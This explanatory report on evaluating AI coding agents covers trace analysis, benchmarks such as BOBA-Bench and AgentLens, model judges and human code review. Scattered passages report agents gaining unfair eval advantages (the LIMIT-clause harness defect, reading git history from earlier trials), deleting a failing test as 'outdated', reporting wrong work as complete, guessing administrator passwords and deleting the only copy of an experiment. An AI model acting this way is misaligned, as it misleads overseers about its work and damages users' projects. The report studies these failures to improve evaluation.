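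Finding the agent's own mistake is harder, because one error often leads to others. Using hundreds of software-engineering runs in which people had labeled every step, Rahman, Kim and colleagues found that the next step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step, compared with 3.0% after a correct one. Rejected commands and repeated actions were usually consequences of earlier mistakes, such as a false assumption about which tools were installed. In 84.1% of failed software-engineering and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so the end of the trace often didn't help locate the mistake.

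A mistake that an agent made during a run may not explain why the run failed. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAJDEBUG* that agents repair some of their errors and that other errors do no harm.

Shen, Tang and colleagues tested for causes of failure directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026). They restarted agents from successive points in 107 failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. If an agent often succeeds when restarted just before a step but rarely when restarted just after it, that step probably caused the failure. Four leading models also marked what they considered the first mistake in each run, but the chance of success did not drop at 66% of the steps they marked. Restarting from the point identified by the estimates raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting from the models' choices did not help.

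### The LIMIT clauses

A trace can also show that a success came from a flaw in the eval. According to Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a newer model once beat its predecessor by nine points on an eval for an AI data analyst. Marius Buleandra of Anthropic was about to send the result to the company's research team but read the transcripts first. He found that the newer model had a habit of adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns, and that this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

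Arize sells evaluation software, and its article is a second-hand account of a talk by Buleandra. The article doesn't identify the defect or say how many of the nine points remained. The harness may have mishandled very large results, which a capped query would avoid.

More trials would have made the misleading difference look more certain instead of exposing the problem, because the newer model did score higher with the faulty harness. Anthropic describes a similar problem in some of its internal evals, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history left by earlier trials.

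### AgentLens and lucky passes

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how often agents pass after working badly. It defines a Lucky Pass as a passing run with weaknesses such as repeated blind retries, a cycle of breaking and repairing the code, no verification, or steps done in a confused order.

The study collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench tasks, all using the same harness. Forty-seven of the tasks had at least five passing runs, enough to build a reference. Fixed rules labelled each step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. Software then merged several passing runs of the same task into a branching map of known solutions, and scored each run out of 100 against a map built without that run. Passing runs that scored below 47 counted as lucky.

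Of the 1,136 passing runs on these tasks, 122 (10.7%) were lucky by this definition. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 runs into five types:

| Type | Runs | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps, with no verification |
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated attempts until one passed |
| Incomplete | 41 | An apparently partial fix that the tests accepted |
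| Excessive exploration | 5 | A very long and unfocused search |
| Different but valid | 15 | A sound approach that the reference runs did not take |

"Lucky" is a poor description of some of these runs. In one of the "different but valid" runs, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix. Excluding runs of that type lowers the overall rate to 9.4%. Excessive exploration is wasteful, but it isn't luck either. In one such run, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix, ran the tests successfully, and then took another 57 steps exploring the codebase.

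The scoring formula explains some of this. Of the 100 points, 65 depend on how closely a run matches the reference runs, 25 on whether the work progressed in an orderly way, and 10 on passing. An unusual but sensible run can therefore score badly. The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary, because Sahoo and colleagues took it from a different score that they had tuned to separate passing runs from failing ones.

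Two of the case studies count as passes on a bug in the Python library Requests, even though their traces show no edits to the library. GPT-5.3-Codex only wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 made no edits at all. An agent can't fix a bug without changing the code, so either the traces are missing an edit, the tests accepted the faulty code, or someone recorded the results incorrectly. The runs look more like errors in the data or the eval than examples of poor process, which is how Sahoo and colleagues treat them.

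The "minimal and unverified" runs are probably the most useful finding. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19. Its fixes in those runs passed the benchmark's tests, but a developer without those tests would have had no evidence that they worked. The model ranked third of the eight by pass rate but sixth by quality score.

The 10.7% figure is not an estimate of how many passes came from chance. That would require rerunning the agents on the same tasks to see whether those with lucky passes succeed less often than those with other passes. AgentLens does not report such a test.

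### Grading the outcome or the path

A team that finds bad habits in an agent's traces may want to grade those habits. Anthropic says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. It warns against requiring a set sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the eval's designers did not anticipate.

But the sample login eval in the same guide requires the agent to read a file in src/auth, use an edit tool and call a tool named run_tests. Anthropic included these checks to illustrate the range of graders. An agent with a correct fix could still fail the last one by running pytest from the command line instead.

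Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, recommend testing for specific intermediate actions. In their example, an agent asked about the weather in Mountain View passes only if it calls a web search tool. Other tests could check whether an agent asks a question when a request is vague, or runs a validator after changing a build file. Mullen and Gunderman argue that when a benchmark score falls, such tests can show which behaviour changed.

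The two companies' advice partly overlaps. Mullen and Gunderman recommend strict checks only for simple tasks with one best solution. For complex tasks, they too advise against requiring a rigid sequence of steps, and suggest judging whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

Grading a step makes sense when the outcome can't show whether the step happened. For example, an agent that answers the weather question from memory might be right by chance. Grading steps also makes sense when an agent could do damage on the way to a correct result. Rahman and colleagues found a run that counted as solved even though the agent had run out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. A simple text search missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

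For the login fix, a sensible path check would require a passing run of the test suite after the last edit, whatever command was used to run it. It could also forbid the agent from guessing administrator passwords, as some agents did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It should not specify which file the agent reads first or which tool it uses to edit the code.

### What a trace leaves uncertain

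Even a complete trace shows only what the agent did, and a record of passing tests has the same gaps as the tests themselves.

The agent's stated reasoning needs similar caution, because the model may not have acted for the reason it gave. Suppose an agent writes "this test is outdated" and then deletes a failing test. The trace proves that the agent wrote this, but not that it deleted the test for that reason. Rahman and colleagues report that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one, but they had to judge this from what the agents wrote. They would have counted an agent as unaware if it noticed an error and changed course without saying so.

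Long traces are also hard to read, so teams use models to read them. Some of the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied had 200 steps. In a simple setting, using a model can work very well. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk. Some of the faults left the final reply unchanged. A model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault. But it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. When the same model checked every step, it caught all of these faults and flagged none of the 100 fault-free runs.

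Models do much worse at finding mistakes in long, realistic runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to identify the first mistake in each run, and the best accuracy was 26.8% on software-engineering runs and 32.3% on computer-use runs. Accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better.

Checking a specific claim against the record seems to be easier. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that extracts each claim from a work report and looks for supporting evidence in the trace. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 9% of its alarms were false. When the same model was only asked in general terms to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 21% of its alarms were false. The researchers measured these rates against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector.

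The detector can raise false alarms by requiring too much evidence. In one case, an agent reported that installing a project's dependencies had created a file called package-lock.json. The trace showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded, and installation normally creates the file. The detector still flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file existed. The detector returns the evidence behind each verdict, so a developer can catch an error like this without reading the whole trace.

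## Can an agent tell whether its own work is correct?

Coding agents often can't tell whether their own work is correct. They test almost everything they submit, but their tests miss many mistakes, and the agents rarely spot those mistakes when reviewing the finished code. They fix more of them when someone tells them that a check has failed, especially if they are told which check.

### Twenty requests in a row

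An ordinary benchmark grades a single change to code that people wrote. In everyday use, an agent gets a series of requests and often builds on its own earlier work before anyone has checked it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduced BOBA-Bench, a benchmark for this situation.

It contains 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Language models wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point, without seeing the developers' code. The agent gets one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and builds on the code it left after the previous request. After every submission, a separate program runs hidden tests for that request and the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request arrives regardless, so any wrong submission is a silent miss. Cuadron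 and Gupta ran ten models, eight times on each chain.

One chain comes from cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how the program treats it. Two of them also had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 got this right. Request 9 was to let all three decorators stack on one function. Working in a new conversation, the agent searched the project's history for behaviour worth preserving, saw that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that it could redesign them. All 41 application tests it could see passed, so it submitted its work. The new hidden test also passed, but two from request 8 now failed, and were still failing at the end of the chain, because a decorator used alone no longer registered anything.

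In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure broke something that had worked before. Of those regressions, 85% affected behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain.

The cleo mistake is understandable, since request 9 didn't mention decorators used alone, and half of the 24 graded attempts failed. A normal project would also have kept the tests for request 8, and the agent could have run them. When Cuadron and Gupta left such tests in the project in a side experiment, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5's success rates on the next request rose by four to five percentage points from about 94%, though the tests also revealed names and conventions that later requests assumed. BOBA-Bench therefore probably overstates how often agents break earlier work in projects that save their tests.

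### Why 95% becomes 51%

The benchmark has several success rates that are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| One request, starting from verified code | About 95% |
| Requests completed within a chain | 66% to 84%, depending on the model |
| Chains that pass every test at the end | 51% on average, from 39% to 67% |
| Chains with no miss or regression along the way | About 40% on average, from 28% to 56% |

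A fall as large as the one from 95% to 51% can happen over 20 requests even if no error makes later work harder, because errors add up. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time will get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Cuadron and Gupta did a similar calculation with each model's own rate of first failures, and it predicted the share of flawless chains to within three percentage points. More chains pass at the end than are flawless throughout, because agents sometimes repair an old mistake while working on something else.

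The 66% to 84% figure also needs careful interpretation, because a request counts as incomplete if a test from an earlier request is still failing. One old mistake can therefore make every later request count as incomplete. Agents introduced a new failure in only 8.6% of requests. In another 18.3%, the only problem was an earlier failure they hadn't repaired. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

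Some failures are not the agent's fault. When a model re-examined the suspicious cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Models both wrote and audited the requests, and no human has reviewed them yet. The tests also don't measure whether a user would have wanted the result or whether the code is readable. All the projects are in Python, and half had no more than 424 lines of code when their first chain began. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to other work, but these limits matter less when comparing the same model's results on the same requests under different conditions.

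### Worse code or missed mistakes?

An agent might struggle late in a chain because its code is generally hard to build on, or because the code contains uncaught mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta argue that uncaught mistakes are the cause, and their controls mostly support this explanation.

To test code quality, one study gave agents the same request starting from either the developers' code or the agent's own code, after both had passed all the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate was one percentage point lower on average with agent-written code, and 3.6 points lower at worst. The comparison includes only cases where an agent had completed all the earlier requests correctly, with retries, so it may leave out the agents' messiest work.

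To test the effect of a missed mistake, they let agents carry on after a silent miss and counted failures only on the next request's own tests. Failures rose by an average of 18 percentage points compared with starting from a verified state. However, the requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta therefore had the same model attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code:

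| Model | Failure rate from the developers' code | Failure rate after its own silent miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The harder requests explained about half of the original increase for Fable 5, a smaller part for Astra, and none for Kimi K3. The remaining increase could be chance for Fable 5, but it is too large to be chance for the other two. A missed mistake seems to make the next request harder, though it's less clear how. The increase persisted even when the next request didn't touch the code from the request with the missed mistake, so building directly on the faulty lines can't fully explain it.

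### What a passing self-test is worth

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions in BOBA-Bench. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Most submissions followed a passing run, which pulls the two figures together, but the figures imply that the rest failed only about 9% of the time. A passing self-test was therefore almost no help in telling good submissions from bad ones.

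Besides editing until their tests pass, agents tend to test what they built, which may not be what they were asked to build. In the cleo chain, the agent checked that stacked decorators worked but had no test for a decorator used alone.

Sometimes an agent's own output contains evidence that its work is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 silent misses by five models in an earlier set of runs. In at least 43 of them, the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure.

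Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied the earlier moment when an agent first sees its tests pass. They replayed about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, and scored the code at intermediate points with hidden tests. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs with a passing self-test. Choosing the right tests helped somewhat. When the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran the existing version of the file that contained the hidden tests, its code was correct 72% of the time, compared with 60% when it ran other tests from the project.

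The 30% isn't comparable to BOBA-Bench's 8.3%, because Yang and colleagues used different tasks and models, turned off extended reasoning where they could, and didn't wait for the agent to decide it had finished.

After the first pass, an agent's behavior depended heavily on the harness. In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, Qwen3.6-27B typically ran 18 more commands and then submitted its code unchanged in 80% to 87% of runs. In the fuller SWE-agent, it changed the code again in nearly half of the runs. These changes fixed 24 failing solutions and broke three correct ones. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, broke more solutions than it fixed with its later changes, so it would have done slightly better by stopping earlier.

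Yang and colleagues stopped Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent once its tests had passed twice on the same code. In a replication, this rule cut the cost by 23% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss of more than two points.

They also asked the agent, at its first passing test, whether to submit. It agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although 61% to 72% of the solutions it kept working on were already correct. It mostly ignored the question and issued its next command, so the low rate may reflect the model's habits more than its judgement.

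### Agents as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta tested judgement more directly by asking ten models to accept or reject finished work. Each model reviewed 2,180 implementations without being told which model wrote them. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests.

Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models failed in two distinct ways, as these four show:

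| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs where it got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Astra caught more wrong code than any other reviewer, about 59%, but only because it rejected most code, including 58% of the correct implementations.

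The GPT models, which were the strict reviewers, each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. Presumably the misunderstanding that caused a mistake also made the code look right in review. A second copy of the same model is therefore a particularly weak check on the first.

The 53% doesn't measure how well models review ordinary code. The author of each wrong implementation in the sample had already submitted it as finished, so the easy mistakes were mostly gone. Some implementations probably failed only because a hidden test was faulty, and accepting those was reasonable. Reviewers with a rubric or better tools may also do better. But the sample does resemble the cases where a team most needs a reviewer, when mistakes have got past the agent's own checks.

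### What outside feedback repairs

Cuadron and Gupta then added an external check. Whenever the hidden tests failed on any of the first 19 requests, they sent the agent that request again in a new conversation, told it that external verification had failed, and instructed it to fix the code. The agent had one chance to do so before the next request.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be due to chance. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point from about 35% to 41%, probably because the agent had to work out again what it had built before it could fix it.

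Telling an agent that something is wrong seems to matter more than giving it another try. In a version of the experiment that kept one conversation going throughout a chain, Cuadron and Gupta also restarted some agents on the same broken code without telling them anything was wrong, and the next request went no better. The next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. The repaired mistakes may have been less serious, so part of that difference would have existed anyway.

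A more specific message helped further. The table shows the share of misses that agents repaired after three kinds of feedback. The first two models started a new conversation for each repair and the other two continued the old one, so rates aren't comparable between the two pairs.

| Model | Conversation | "Verification failed", once | Failing tests named, once | "Verification failed", up to four times |
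|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | New | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Continued | 30.0% | 46.4% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K3 | Continued | 29.5% | 46.8% | 52.6% |

Naming the failing tests once helped agents that continued the old conversation about as much as three or four plain rejections, but for agents that started a new one, even four rejections helped much less than the names. A test's name can reveal which behaviour is wrong, while an agent told only "verification failed" has to guess. Agents also made bolder changes when given the names, and in new conversations they broke a working test in about 12% of those rounds, compared with 5% to 7% after a plain rejection.

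This is a good reason for someone using an agent to try each feature before asking for the next one and to describe what went wrong. In the cleo case, "a decorator used alone no longer registers a command" would be much more useful than "it's broken".

Feedback can help an agent even when some of it is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta tested GPT-5.6 on 100 chains, sometimes rejecting work that was correct. It completed 44% of the chains with no feedback and 60% with accurate feedback. It completed 58% when they also rejected one correct submission in ten, but only 47% when they rejected half. These agents kept their conversation history, and they broke working code after only about 1.5% of false alarms. Agents that started a new conversation broke it after 3.5% to 11.4% of false alarms at the one-in-ten rate, perhaps because they no longer had the earlier reasoning for why the code was right.

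### Reporting success, or reporting a problem

Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1,750-run experiment in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of them. Cuadron and Gupta cite Mehta's *Confident and Wrong* (2026) and Advani's study of customer-service agents as further evidence that agents report wrong work as complete.

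An agent that reports wrong work as complete may not know it is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' blocked repair tasks, however, agents had evidence that they needed outside help, and they could always end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified. Many still continued until they ran out of steps, though far fewer did so when they had a tool for requesting human help.

Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B requested help in only about a fifth of the runs that needed it. For that model, Chen and colleagues added a simple monitor to the harness that checked for telltale combinations of errors, using only error messages the agent had already seen, and then reminded the agent to review what it could still do. In a separate set of blocked tasks, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the obstacle after each accepted request, and the share of tasks the agent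 then solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Encouraging agents to ask for help can also make them give up too soon. In ten runs with the help tool, the agent handed over an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra.

The requests for help also described the obstacle more fully than the state of the work. A model graded 3,149 of them and found that 99.7% fully described what was blocking the agent, but 35.7% were incomplete about what the agent had changed, what remained to do and what it had verified. Chen and colleagues recommend explicitly asking for each of these in the form.

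## What do human reviewers and model judges add to tests?

Human and model reviewers can assess qualities that tests rarely measure, such as readability and whether the agent understood the request. In one study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests. But human reviewers are inconsistent and short of time, and a team needs to compare a model's verdicts with those of people before relying on the model.

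### What tests leave out

Suppose an agent fixes the empty-password login and the whole test suite passes. The fix could still have any of these faults:

| Quality | Possible fault | Why the tests still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | The check is spread over three functions with misleading names | Names don't change the result |
| Fit with the codebase | The agent wrote a new password check although the project already had one | Both give the same answers for now |
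| Needless complexity | An option that nobody requested lets some accounts skip the check | No test turns the option on |
| Security | The log records what people type when a login fails, including mistyped passwords | The test only looks for the auth_blocked event |
| Understanding of the request | The developer meant every way of logging in, but the fix covers only the website | The tests only use the website |

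Someone who notices the logged passwords can write a test for them, but noticing them usually requires reading the code. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted development, describes faults that a working demonstration did not reveal, including out-of-date packages and a fix that silently turned off input validation. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught them.

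Reviewers see such faults fairly often. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Of those asked, 27% said they came across subtly incorrect code at least half the time, and 27% said the same about code that duplicated existing functionality. One interviewee complained that models add code for needs that may never arise, so a reviewer can't tell whether the author wanted it.

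### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often project maintainers would accept code changes that pass a benchmark's tests. It recruited four active maintainers to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on pytest and one on the documentation tool Sphinx. METR asked them to accept each change or request revisions as they normally would, and did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

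The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline. For example, suppose an agent passes the tests on 50 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 17 of those changes. Dividing 17% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 25%, which is 25 percentage points below the agent's 50% test score.

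On average, the real gap was about 24 percentage points, or about 35 without the adjustment. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. That seems reasonable, because in a small check of 27 issues, METR found only one where the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer would accept.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes had bugs or didn't fix the reported problem, some broke unrelated code, and some worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The gap therefore includes both bugs that the tests missed and working code that a maintainer wouldn't want to look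 after.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each submitted a first draft and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers can usually revise their work before a project merges it. METR says feedback or better prompting might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the human baseline and widened the gap. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

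The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so "about half" is a poor estimate for current agents. The study also doesn't show whether the gap is closing. Maintainer acceptance seemed to improve more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

### How a model judge works

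A model judge is a language model that grades work against written criteria, called a rubric. Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and with a model where grading needs more flexibility, because a model costs more and may give the same work different grades.

"Is this good code?" is a bad criterion, because two experienced developers could easily answer it differently. For the login fix, a team might use narrower questions and give the judge what it needs to answer each one:

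| Quality | Question | Evidence for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with the codebase | Does the fix use the project's existing password check? | The change and the file containing that check |
| Needless complexity | Does every new option serve the request? | The request and the change |
| Security | Can the log ever contain a password? | The change and the log from several failed logins |
| Understanding of the request | Does the fix cover every way of logging in? | The request, the change and a list of login routes |

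Anthropic suggests having a separate judge grade each quality, because a single judge that has just given the code a high grade for tidiness might grade its security more leniently. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make up an answer. For example, "Unknown" would be the right answer to the last question if the judge didn't have the list of login routes.

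It's usually best not to show reviewers the agent's own account of its work. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service for running agents, the grader has a separate context window (the text a model can see at one time). According to *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing the grader. Human reviewers need similar protection. One participant in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* said a confidently worded summary had dissuaded them from reviewing carefully.

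### Comparing the judge with people

To calibrate a judge, a team has people review a sample of changes and compares their verdicts with the judge's. Here is an invented sample of 200 changes:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Judge answers "unknown" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 132 | 12 | 6 | 150 |
| People reject | 15 | 25 | 10 | 50 |

The judge accepted 15 of the 50 bad changes, a false-pass rate of 30%. It rejected 12 of the 150 good ones, a false-rejection rate of 8%. Overall, it agreed with people on 173 of the 200 changes, or 86.5%, but a judge that accepted everything would score 75%. Agreement alone is therefore a poor measure when most changes are good.

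This judge is still useful. A quarter of all the changes were bad, but only about 10% of those it accepted were (15 of 147). The "unknown" answers also help, because the team can send those 16 changes to a person. If the judge had accepted them all instead, its false-pass rate would have been 50%.

With only 50 bad changes in the sample, the true false-pass rate could plausibly range from about 19% to 44%. A team that rewrites the rubric to fix the judge's mistakes should test the new version on fresh changes, since the rubric may be overfitted to the old ones.

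Human verdicts can also be wrong. METR's maintainers objected to a third of the changes their own projects had merged, and no model judge could reliably match reviewers that inconsistent. When two people label each change and discuss the cases where they differ, they learn which criteria are too vague to apply.

### What a separate grader improves

Osmani cites a gain of up to 10 percentage points from using a separate grader. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* reports that gain from internal tests of "structured file generation", not coding. The later announcement gives gains of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations.

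The baseline was a standard prompting loop. Adding the grader also added a rubric and a chance to revise, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grader's judgement. An agent with the same rubric and an extra attempt, but no grader, might have improved too. Documents also suit this method, because a grader can see most of what matters in the finished file. Judging whether code is correct seems harder. On BOBA-Bench's matched pairs of right and wrong code, models' verdicts were barely better than guesses.

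### AI code review at work

In AI code review, model judges review pull requests, usually by commenting on particular lines. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced an Anthropic service that sends a team of agents to review each pull request. Anthropic said that its code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that reviewing had become a bottleneck. According to a summary on daily.dev, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked under 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, because a busy engineer may ignore a bad comment instead of marking it incorrect.

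Developers elsewhere report more mistakes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate at least that often. Yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. An AI reviewer that misses many bugs can still help someone who would have missed more without it. These results are developers' opinions, and the survey didn't count bugs.

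AI review didn't seem to solve the problem of volume. Developers who used AI for review found it slightly harder to keep up than those who didn't, probably because the people with the most to review were more likely to try it.

Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say that Anthropic's Claude Code team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts (merged changes that someone later undoes) or incidents. The developer paddo (2026) describes the process in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the earlier conversation. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, and only findings that pass the vote get posted. A separate security review and the continuous integration checks can each block the merge. Finally, a classifier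 rates the risk of the change to decide how much human approval it needs, if any.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The team reverts a change only when someone notices a problem and considers it serious enough, so the revert rate is a poor measure of readability or undiscovered security holes. There was also no comparison group, so better models or smaller changes could explain some of the improvement.

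The process can also use a lot of computing time. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and one reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change.

Paddo's main objection is that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. That supports using a different model as a reviewer, as does BOBA-Bench, where GPT models were especially likely to accept their own mistakes. But the logs come from one developer, who may have requested a second opinion mainly on risky changes. They also don't show how many bugs another review by Claude would have found, or how many Claude would have found in work that the other model had passed.

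### How closely do people look?

Many agent-written changes in open-source projects have no recorded human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 33,596 such changes from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. These figures cover only recorded review, and a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting.

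In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans'. The kind of participation differed, however. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human work. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include short ones such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

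*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives similar results for open-source AI projects. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per line of code did fall, which suggests people were looking less closely.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), and 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. With AI-written code, they were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient and more often wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

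Reviewers' behaviour in experiments is less reassuring. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at a part for up to 60% longer when it had the label, but their eyes moved across it in much the same way, which the researchers took to mean that they were no more thorough. The study didn't measure whether the extra time helped them find the faults planted in the code. Rahman and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small revisions. Labelling revisions as AI-generated made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was more complex.

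This is a problem when agents produce large changes quickly. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% of developers said they saw oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 13% saw them less often. Asked about reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to, 47% said they did this more often and 19% less often. More than half found reviewing more mentally draining. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests).

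Gəruslu (2026) argues in *Human Oversight and Overload* that these costs can cancel out the time saved by generating code. The argument is plausible but rests on eight sources from summer 2025, seven of them by practitioners, and Gəruslu presents it as a set of patterns to investigate. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing an AI-written implementation took three to four times as long as generating it. Using AI would still save time if writing the code by hand took longer than generating and reviewing it combined.

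Outside software companies, people may read even less of the code AI writes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed scientists' descriptions of how they checked AI-written code. About 53% ran it to see whether it worked, 19% read it and 3% mentioned a test suite.

### Reading the code or reviewing the evidence

The best argument for reading every line is that a reader can notice a fault nobody thought to check for. A report on the fix that turned off input validation could have shown a pass for every criterion if none of them mentioned validation. Reading also keeps people familiar with the code. The blog post *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that programmers who write a difficult change themselves will fail unless they first understand the system. Someone reviewing an agent's change can approve it without that understanding once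 it has passed the automated checks. The Claude Code team accepts this loss of understanding and says that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase. The consequences may only become clear when something breaks that the agents can't fix.

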